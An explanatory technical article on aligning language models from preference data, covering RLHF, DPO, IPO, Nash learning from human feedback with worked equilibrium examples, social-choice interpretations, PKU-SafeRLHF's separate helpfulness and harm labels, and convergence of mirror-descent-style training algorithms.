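# Game-theoretic preference optimisation for language models, and how it compares with risk-adjusted and safety-constrained training

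## How do language models learn from preferences?

Game-theoretic preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers, judged by people or other AI systems. It aims to produce a model whose answers no rival model can beat in such comparisons. It modifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gives each answer a single score and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant paradigm. Risk-adjusted training and safety-constrained training change other parts of RLHF, so all three approaches are easiest to understand after standard RLHF.

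### Comparisons and the reference policy

Given a prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses y, called a policy and written π(y | x). Developers first train the model to continue a very large body of text, both good and bad. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not teach it to prefer good responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them as often as people do.

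Developers then usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good responses. The resulting model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Preference training starts from this model, and the trained policy has to stay close to it.

Preference training needs comparisons between responses. For each prompt, the reference policy produces two responses and an annotator picks the better one. Each record holds the prompt, the winner y_w and the loser y_l, but not how much better the winner was. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations because the annotator only has to recognise the better answer, not write it.

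Annotators disagree, so the natural quantity to learn is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) write the probability of preferring response y to response y′, given prompt x, as P(y ≻ y′ | x). The probabilities of preferring y to y′ and y′ to y add up to one. A preference model takes both responses as input and estimates this probability directly, unlike the standard method.

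### From comparisons to one score

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each response has one score r and that score differences fix the preference probabilities:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A score gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means that the better response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Because only differences enter the formula, adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The scores can rank responses, but they have no meaningful zero.

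Developers train a reward model to estimate the scores. They typically take the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded comparisons, which pushes winners' scores above losers' scores. The loss is 0.31 for a pair the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1, and 1.31 for a pair it orders wrongly by the same gap.

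The next stage trains the policy against the reward model. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It equals zero when the two policies match and grows as π shifts probability towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The strength β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those on which developers trained it, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

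This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. A line of algebra turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_ref exp(r/β)/Z).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it vanishes only when its two arguments coincide. The best policy is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

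Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 10% and response B a probability of 90%, and A scores one point higher. Training raises A's probability to about 23% with β = 1 and to about 94% with β = 0.2. A smaller β therefore lets the same reward model move the policy further from the reference.

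Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, the training code subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each score, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the better-scoring responses more likely. This works, but it requires running several large networks at once and sampling new text throughout training.

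### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by solving the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and in that difference the term cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

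−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The DPO loss is computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the two responses. Training on it raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied scores put in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With it, DPO matched or beat PPO-based training at controlling sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

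DPO represents the scores implicitly in the policy, but it still assumes that each response has one score and that the Bradley–Terry model links those scores to the comparisons.

### What one score cannot express

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank the responses A, B and C:

- Group 1: A over B over C
- Group 2: B over C over A
- Group 3: C over A over B

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each of these preferences holds with probability 2/3. Under Bradley–Terry, a probability of 2/3 requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69. The gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would each have to equal 0.69, but they sum to zero. Replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula would not help, because any scoring that puts the majority's choice higher would have to place A above B, B above C and C above A. The cycle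 comes from pooling the annotators' preferences, since each annotator's own preferences are consistent.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% everywhere. The KL-regularised solution is then the unchanged reference policy, so the annotators' preferences have no effect on it. Munos and colleagues study a similar three-way cycle in which one type of person is slightly rarer than the others. The fitted reward then slightly favours one response, and a policy that maximises expected reward with no KL penalty always gives that response. If the imbalance is reversed, the policy switches to a different response. A KL penalty makes the shift gradual, at a rate that depends on β.

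*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward function can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle of this kind, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. With three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. With at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

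That last result assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from a random model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest, so a large set always contains many near-equals. A cycle somewhere in the set also need not affect the choice of the best response. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them. The theorem shows that a perfect reward model will rarely exist for a large set of responses, but not how much quality a typical trained model loses as a result.

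Munos and colleagues show that maximising the score can conflict with maximising the chance of winning, even when preferences contain no cycles and Bradley–Terry describes them exactly. For example, a model that scores 1 on each of two prompts has an average score of 1 and wins 73% of comparisons against a rival that scores 0 on both. A model that scores 10 on one prompt and −2 on the other has an average score of 4 but wins only 56% against the same rival, because a higher score barely raises the chance of winning once a win is nearly certain.

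### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dangerous requests create a different difficulty, because an annotator asked which response is better must weigh usefulness against harm and report only the outcome. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset, built at Peking University, that records the two judgements separately. It contains 44,600 prompts, about 265,000 question–answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference annotations, some with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness and others with one overall verdict. Language models wrote most of the prompts, which the team designed to invite harmful answers, and fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama family wrote the responses.

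Annotators, assisted by GPT-4, first judge each response for harm across 19 categories such as cybercrime, violence and privacy violation. They judge the question and the response together, so a refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe. They also assign each unsafe response one of three severity levels. Minor harm is slight and lawful, and a person can deal with it alone. Moderate harm may injure or kill individuals and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. Moderate cases make up 72.5% of the unsafe responses, and the rest are split almost evenly between the other two levels.

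The annotators then compare two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A helpful response is accurate, informative and follows instructions. The annotation guide warns that safety often conflicts with these qualities, because bomb-making instructions, for example, are more dangerous when they are more accurate and complete. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, illustrates the conflict with the request "How can I get the most effective poisons?" A response that begins "Sure, you can…" receives the label "better", and a refusal receives the label "safer".

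Reducing such a conflict to a single score requires a fixed weighting of the two objectives. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives an example from this dataset in which the request is for a senator's home address. Reward models scored a response that supplied an address at 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, and a refusal at −0.46 and 15.13. In a weighted sum, the refusal scores higher unless helpfulness counts at least about four and a half times as much as harmlessness. Neither scale has natural units, so the comparisons alone don't determine the right weight.

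The harm label adds information to the harmlessness comparison, because the safer of two responses may still be unsafe. In one pair that Ji and colleagues print, both responses explain how to break into a government database and both are labelled "severe harm", yet annotators still had to choose one as less harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked 43,452 pairs from the dataset with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and classed 82.2% of the "chosen" responses as unsafe. That share is surprisingly high, given that the dataset's annotators labelled only about half of all responses unsafe. Either GPT-4o-mini was much stricter than the annotators or the sample contained unusually many bad pairs. The labels are also noisy, with GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreeing on 82.3% of judgements.

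A cost model learns from the harm labels to assign each response a number C(x, y) that is higher for more harmful responses. Ji and colleagues train it with the loss −log σ(s · C(x, y)), where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This loss pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the cost therefore has a meaningful zero, so a developer can use it to state a limit. In a check against human safety grades, zero fell at the boundary between the grades annotators treated as unsafe and those they treated as safe.

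Ji and colleagues found that models trained with the separate labels beat their starting versions more often than models trained with the single overall verdict, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. For the model built on Llama 2, the win rate on harmlessness was 94.0% with separate labels and 88.6% with the single verdict. The training algorithm also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

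### Three departures from the standard recipe

One response to these problems is to treat training as a game between policies. Munos and colleagues drop the score and keep the preference model, which can assign a probability of 2/3 to each step of the cycle without contradiction. They then train towards a Nash policy, which wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy.

Another approach is to weight bad outcomes more heavily. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that the game still optimises an average. A model that wins 70% of comparisons on every prompt has about the same average win rate as one that wins 78% on nine prompts in ten and always loses on the tenth. Risk measures distinguish between these models. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes, and entropic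 risk is an average that gives more weight to low payoffs.

The remaining alternative is to constrain harm. Safe RLHF, the best-known method for this, keeps the reward for helpfulness but limits the average harm score given by a cost model. Once the average reaches that limit, no gain in helpfulness can offset additional harm.

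## What does it mean to align a model by playing a game?

In the game that Munos and colleagues propose, each of two players chooses a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first player's answer. The first player's payoff is the average of this probability:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)],

where x comes from the distribution of prompts, y from π and y′ from π′. The second player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). Developers deploy only one policy. The opponent is there to define which policy they should aim for.

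### A policy that no rival beats

The target is the policy with the best worst case:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The inner minimum picks the rival that does most damage to π, and the outer maximum picks the π that suffers least from it.

The guarantee of winning half the time follows from antisymmetry, the rule that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. Any policy therefore scores exactly one half against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that, because the rival might use the same policy. To show that some policy does guarantee one half, Munos and colleagues rely on von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which implies that a player who may randomise loses nothing by committing to a policy before the opponent does. A player who moves second can score one half by copying the opponent, so by the theorem a player who moves first can secure the same score. The policy π* thus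 wins at least half the time against every rival. It is a Nash equilibrium because when both players use it, neither gains by switching.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. Each response loses to one of the others, so some rival beats any policy that always gives the same answer. The Nash policy answers A with probability 2/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 4/7. Its win rates are:

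- against A: (2/7)(0.5) + (1/7)(0.1) + (4/7)(0.6) = 0.5
- against B: (2/7)(0.9) + (1/7)(0.5) + (4/7)(0.3) = 0.5
- against C: (2/7)(0.4) + (1/7)(0.7) + (4/7)(0.5) = 0.5

A rival that mixes the three responses scores an average of these numbers, which is again one half.

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Measured as win probability above one half, the margins are 0.2 for B over C, 0.1 for C over A and 0.4 for A over B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 2:1:4. C is the most common answer even though its only win is the narrowest of the three. A rival can exploit C only by answering B, but B loses to A so heavily that giving A a modest probability removes the advantage.

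These three probabilities add up to 2.2, but annotators with consistent rankings could produce a total of at most 2, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. A learned preference model can exceed this limit, and the game's mathematics still applies when it does.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the population. If the three types of annotator in their three-way cycle make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, whereas reward maximisation would pick just one.

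### Adding the KL penalty

In practice both players pay for moving away from the reference policy, and the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The penalty serves much the same purpose as in RLHF. Munos and colleagues add that it can keep the model near a policy that developers know to be safe. They also prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularised equilibrium, also known in game theory as a quantal response equilibrium.

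The solution from the previous section gives its form. Fix the opponent at π*. The opponent's own penalty is then a constant, and the player maximises

E[P(y ≻ π*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where P(y ≻ π*) is the chance that response y beats a response drawn from π*. This is the standard RLHF objective with the win rate in place of the reward, so the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β). At equilibrium the best reply to π* is π* itself, and therefore

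log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y ≻ π*)/β + constant.

Because π* appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point condition that can't be evaluated directly, so training algorithms approach the solution step by step. The condition also limits how far training can move the policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β).

With a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, the equilibrium of the example depends on β as follows:

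| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.4% | 14.8% | 41.8% |
| 0.01 | 30.6% | 13.4% | 56.0% |
| no penalty | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% |

When the penalty is strong, the opponent stays close to the reference policy, an even mixture of the three responses, and A does best against that mixture. As the penalty weakens, the opponent chooses A more often and B less often, so C becomes the better reply.

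The penalty also weakens the guarantee of winning half the time against every rival, which holds exactly only when β is zero. With β = 1, a rival that always answers A beats the regularised equilibrium 59% of the time. The rival's KL penalty of 1.10 more than cancels this advantage inside the game, but a user who compares the two models' answers doesn't subtract a penalty.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define it as

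DualGap(π) = max_π₁ J(π₁, π) − min_π₂ J(π, π₂),

where J is the first player's payoff, with any KL terms included. The gap is never negative and is zero only at equilibrium. Without the penalty, antisymmetry reduces it to twice the best rival's win rate, minus one. In the example, always answering A has a gap of 0.2, because C beats it 60% of the time. Always answering B has a gap of 0.8, and the β = 0.1 policy in the table has a gap of about 0.035. For a real language model nobody can search through every possible rival. Testing against the rivals that happen to be available can show that the gap is large but cannot prove that it is small.

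### Fixed opponents and unbounded rewards

A developer can keep the win rate as the objective without playing a game. Azar and colleagues did this in 2023 with identity preference optimisation (IPO). As Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, present it, IPO maximises

E[P(y ≻ y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y drawn from π and y′ from a fixed policy μ, usually the one that generated the comparison data. The solution is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β). This is the equilibrium condition with μ in place of π*, and since μ doesn't change, the right-hand side is known in advance.

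IPO reaches this solution with a loss on recorded pairs, much as DPO does:

(log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β))².

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by exactly 1/(2β), and it grows if training overshoots. When annotators disagree, the targets partly cancel. If 90% of the labels favour A over B, the average target is (0.9 − 0.1)/(2β) = 0.4/β, which is the difference between the two win rates divided by β.

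DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. If two responses, A and B, start out equally likely and 90% of annotators prefer A, DPO with β = 1 gives A a probability of 90%, whereas IPO and the regularised game give it about 60%. The same β evidently has different effects in different methods, so these figures alone don't show that IPO or the game is too cautious. The difference is more serious when the labels are unanimous, because the Bradley–Terry score gap is infinite and DPO drives the losing response's probability to zero whatever the value of β. IPO and the game stop when the winner's probability reaches 62% for β = 1, or 99.3% for β = 0.1. Unanimous labels are common, since a pair judged by only one annotator always looks unanimous.

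*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same explanation: DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term, while preferences are bounded. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues showed the overfitting in a small synthetic problem, where IPO avoided it.

When there are three possible responses, a policy trained against a fixed opponent can lose to another policy. Against an opponent that answers A, B and C equally often, A wins 60% of comparisons, B 43% and C 47%. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives A a probability of 69%, compared with 43% in the game. As β shrinks towards zero, IPO's policy approaches always answering A, and a policy that always answers C beats that 60% of the time. Cai and colleagues note more generally that IPO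 finds the best reply to one predetermined policy and offers no protection against stronger ones.

Calandriello and colleagues connect the two approaches. They show that if the policy being trained generates both responses in every comparison, so that its opponent changes with it, the stationary point of the IPO loss is exactly the regularised equilibrium. DPO does not reach that equilibrium under the same change. With only two possible responses, its stationary point matches the equilibrium only if annotators split evenly between them.

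### The game as a voting rule

Voting theorists have studied the solution to the unregularised game since the 1960s. They call it a maximal lottery, a distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats in majority comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that for a single prompt with finitely many responses, the Nash policy and the maximal lottery are the same. If one response beats each of the others by majority (a Condorcet winner), the lottery always selects it.

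Reward training corresponds to a different rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. In the running example, the Borda winner is A.

The two rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) imagine five people choosing a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so reward training favours red. The maximal lottery always picks blue, the first choice of three of the five people. If green is removed from the list, reward training switches to blue, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Maura-Rivero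 and colleagues regard both the original choice of red and the switch to blue as defects of reward training.

The case against red is less clear than they suggest. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and report the standard complaint that it rewards bland answers. Whether it is better to pick the majority's favourite or the more broadly acceptable answer depends on the prompt. Picking the majority's favourite seems reasonable for a matter of taste, but less so when the minority objects strongly.

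The stronger argument for the game is its worst-case guarantee when comparisons don't record how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Without that information, any rule based on comparisons can miss the response with the highest average benefit. Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case analysis by Gölz and colleagues, in which each annotator has hidden scores between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry choices. A parameter η sets how reliably annotators choose the response they score higher. The analysis computes the ratio of the best achievable average score to the policy's own, so a lower ratio is better. For large η, the Nash policy's ratio is at most about η/2, and no other rule based on one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower one. Reward training without a KL penalty can have a ratio at least twice as high. With the penalty, the Nash guarantee still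 holds relative to policies that move no further from the reference. But η/2 is a weak guarantee when η is large, and it describes the worst possible population of annotators rather than a typical one.

Near-copies of a response cause a further difficulty. An exact copy doesn't affect the maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can, however close it is. Language models often produce near-copies because they can word the same answer in many ways. If 50.1% of annotators prefer one of two wordings and no other response beats it, that wording receives all the probability.

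### When a narrow majority takes everything

The same thing happens to answers that differ in substance. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer response A to each alternative. Always answering A is then the only policy that wins at least half the time against every rival, because any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to it. The unregularised game therefore gives A all the probability, and the model never gives the answers that the other 49% of annotators prefer.

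A KL penalty softens this. With two responses, an even reference policy and a 51–49 split, A receives 52.5% of the probability at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.01 and almost all of it at β = 0.001. But this protection for the minority's answer depends on the reference policy. If that policy gave the answer only 1% probability, training with β = 0.1 would leave it at about 0.9%, even though 49% of annotators prefer it.

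Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy always chooses the Condorcet winner if one exists and otherwise mixes at least three responses. They present this mixing as a way of preserving minority preferences without a penalty. In their random model of annotators, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. The protection for minority preferences therefore depends on cycles in the majority preferences. If Bradley–Terry describes the population exactly and no two responses tie, a Condorcet winner exists and the Nash policy does not mix.

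A different payoff might do better, so Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the preference probability t with a general function Ψ(t). They ask when the solution stays inside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it by majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member, and in the running example all three responses belong. For functions continuous at one half, the solution always stays inside if and only if two conditions hold:

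- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below one half

Many functions satisfy both conditions, including the raw probability and log(t/(1 − t)). The second is the payoff that turns the game into reward maximisation when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Ψ can also represent the error of an imperfect preference model. The result is then fairly reassuring, because the model can misjudge the size of a majority without leading the policy outside the Smith set, provided it identifies which response the majority prefers and remains antisymmetric. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee antisymmetry. The model can also easily pick the wrong side of a narrow majority. If it estimates 49% where the truth is 51%, the unregularised solution can move all its probability to another response.

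Staying inside the Smith set does little to ensure fairness to minorities, so Shi and colleagues also examine a stricter standard called preference matching. When Bradley–Terry holds, a preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If people split 51–49 between two responses, the policy produces them 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function Ψ makes this policy the unique solution of the game for every population. The proof covers any payoff that has a fixed value when a response is compared with itself and otherwise depends smoothly on the ratio of the two target probabilities. Payoffs outside this class can work, but the ones they construct require either the exact target probabilities or the total number of possible responses, neither of which is available for a language model.

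The theorem concerns games without a KL penalty. If the game has a KL penalty with β = 1, the payoff is log(t/(1 − t)), and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the equilibrium is exactly the preference-matching policy. This exception is mostly theoretical, because no useful language model has such a reference policy.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show how the lost diversity hurts performance when a user can choose among several answers. They let the model produce k responses and compare the user's favourite with a rival's single response. The highest win rate that can be guaranteed for every population is k/(k + 1), or 80% with four responses. Sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy guarantees much less. For any small margin, there is a population in which the guaranteed win rate stays within that margin of one half, however large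 k is, because the policy keeps repeating the majority's answer.

Their remedy is a game with k + 1 players, in which each player's response must beat the user's favourite among the other k. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and a rival can do no better by switching to another policy, so k samples from the equilibrium policy win at least k/(k + 1) of the time. Suppose 51% of users prefer response A, 49% prefer response B, and k = 2. The equilibrium policy answers A about 50.5% of the time, and two samples from it satisfy the user at least as well as any rival's answer in at least 87.5% of cases. For two samples from the Nash policy, the figure is only 51% against a rival that answers B. However, diversity weakens the guarantee when the user sees only one response. Cai and Zheng then guarantee their policy a win rate of only 1/(k + 1), compared with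 one half for the Nash policy.

### What the payoff averages over

All these guarantees concern an average over annotators, the opponent's responses and prompts. The preference model does the averaging over annotators. A preference probability of 0.5 may mean that annotators are indifferent, or that two halves of the population hold strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish these cases, but two are enough under mild structural assumptions. Because the game uses only the pooled probability, a policy can win half the time overall and still lose every comparison among the members of some group.

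Averaging over responses also hides differences between them. In the running example, the Nash policy scores one half against a rival that always answers B, but it has a 90% chance of winning when it answers A and a 30% chance when it answers C. A user who receives C gets a response that most people like less than B. The payoff would be the same if every response had an even chance of winning.

Averaging over prompts is harmless in the idealised theory, where a policy can respond to each prompt independently. The equilibrium policy must then win at least half the time against any rival on every prompt that occurs, because otherwise a rival could copy it on all the other prompts and beat it on the one where it is weak. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving on common requests may make it worse on rare ones, including dangerous ones.

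## How do the algorithms reach the equilibrium?

At the regularised equilibrium, a policy is the best reply to itself. Without a KL penalty, an algorithm that repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best reply to it never settles in the three-response game from the previous section, because the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Practical algorithms therefore move only part of the way towards a best reply at each update. They differ in which opponent they reply to and how they take the step.

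### One loss for several methods

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write several of these algorithms as gradient steps on a generalised IPO loss:

E[(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] − [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ)]/β)²].

The responses y and y′ are drawn from a sampling distribution ρ, and μ is the opponent. The two logarithms measure how far training has raised y relative to y′. The last term is the target for this increase, and it equals the difference between the two responses' win rates against μ, divided by β. For example, against an opponent that answers A, B and C equally often, A wins 60% of comparisons and B wins 43.3%. With β = 0.1, training should therefore raise the log-odds of A over B by 1.67. The loss is zero when every pair meets its target, which happens when π is the best reply to μ.

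The gradient has a simple form if each response has its own adjustable score θ(y), with π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). It is

2Σ(ρ)(θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β),

where Pμ lists every response's win rate against μ. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the gap between the current scores and those of the best reply. If the opponent is the current policy, this gap vanishes exactly at the regularised equilibrium. The matrix Σ(ρ) depends only on how often ρ produces each response.

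When ρ is uniform, a suitably scaled gradient step gives

θ_new = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβ(θ_ref + Pμ/β),

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. Here η is the step size. The new scores lie a fraction ηβ of the way from the old scores to those of the best reply. In terms of probabilities,

π_new(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ μ)).

Nobody knows the exact win rates for a language model, so the training code can instead draw a third response from the opponent and check whether y and y′ each beat it. Zhou and colleagues prove that replacing the win rates with these two yes-or-no judgements leaves the average gradient unchanged.

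Uniform sampling is also impossible, because most strings of words are meaningless. Sampling from the current policy is the natural substitute, but each response's score then moves in proportion to how often the policy produces it, so rare responses adjust slowly. In simulated games with ten responses, Zhou and colleagues found that this version did not converge at a geometric rate even when they computed its gradients exactly.

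### Playing against the current model

In online IPO, described in the previous section, the current model generates both responses and so serves as its own opponent. A preference model judges each pair, and the training code applies the ordinary IPO loss, treating the two responses as fixed data for that step. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the regularised equilibrium is this procedure's only stationary point. They also prove that its average gradient equals that of self-play, in which a policy is updated to increase its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. These results establish where training would stop, but not that it gets there or how quickly.

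With uniform sampling, replying to the current model gives the formula above with μ = π. Game theorists call this update online mirror descent. To see how it can fail, take the running example with no penalty, a uniform starting policy and η = 5. The initial win rates of A, B and C are 0.600, 0.433 and 0.467. The update multiplies each probability by exp(5 × win rate) and rescales, which gives 51%, 22% and 26%. The Nash policy gives A only 2/7, or 29%, so the first update has already moved A's share in the wrong direction. A does well against an even mixture, but C makes up most of the equilibrium policy, and A loses to C. Further updates give:

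| Updates | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | 51% | 22% | 26% | 56% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.5% | 51% | 55% |
| 10 | 8% | 1% | 91% | 65% |
| 17 | 7% | 77% | 15% | 79% |
| 20 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 58% |

Without a penalty, the policy circles the equilibrium in ever wider swings. Each response keeps gaining probability after it passes its equilibrium share, until the response that beats it becomes the better reply. A smaller fixed step size slows this movement away from the equilibrium but never stops it.

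The average of the first 20 policies, including the starting one, behaves much better. It gives A 27%, B 20% and C 53%, and no rival beats it more than 53% of the time. The practical drawback of this average-iterate convergence is that a developer who wants the average policy has to keep every model from training and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the models' parameters takes less storage, but it doesn't produce the average of their response distributions. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore aims for last-iterate convergence, in which the final model itself approaches the equilibrium.

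A KL penalty helps because it pulls the policy back towards the reference at every update. In the running example, a calculation for policies close to the equilibrium shows that the plain update converges at step sizes below about 8.6 when β = 0.1, but only below about 1.8 when β = 0.01. Similarly, in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, plain mirror descent did about as well as their more elaborate method at larger values of β, and the gap was widest at β = 0.01. A developer who wants the final policy to be hard to beat needs a small β, but the plain update is least stable when β is small.

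### Mixing in the reference policy

Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed, differs from online mirror descent only in the opponent, which is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, proportional to π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ). Because the reference policy stays fixed, the policy responds less to its own recent changes. Without a penalty, the mixture is just the current policy, so Nash-MD does not prevent cycling.

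Munos and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence. If the step size at update t is 2/(β(t + 2)), the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the final policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T updates. With β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates, although actual convergence may be much faster. With a fixed step size η, the divergence shrinks geometrically at first and then levels off at no more than 2η/β, because the policy ends up as the best reply to the mixture and not to itself.

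Implementations for language models usually fix the reference policy's weight in the mixture, often at 0.125. Calandriello and colleagues show that if this weight is λ, training stops when the mixture, not the trained policy, is the equilibrium of a game with penalty β/(1 − λ). With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.125, that penalty is 0.114, so the target shifts only slightly. They also propose IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the mixture and applies the IPO loss to them. IPO-MD stops at the same policy as fixed-weight Nash-MD but takes a different path.

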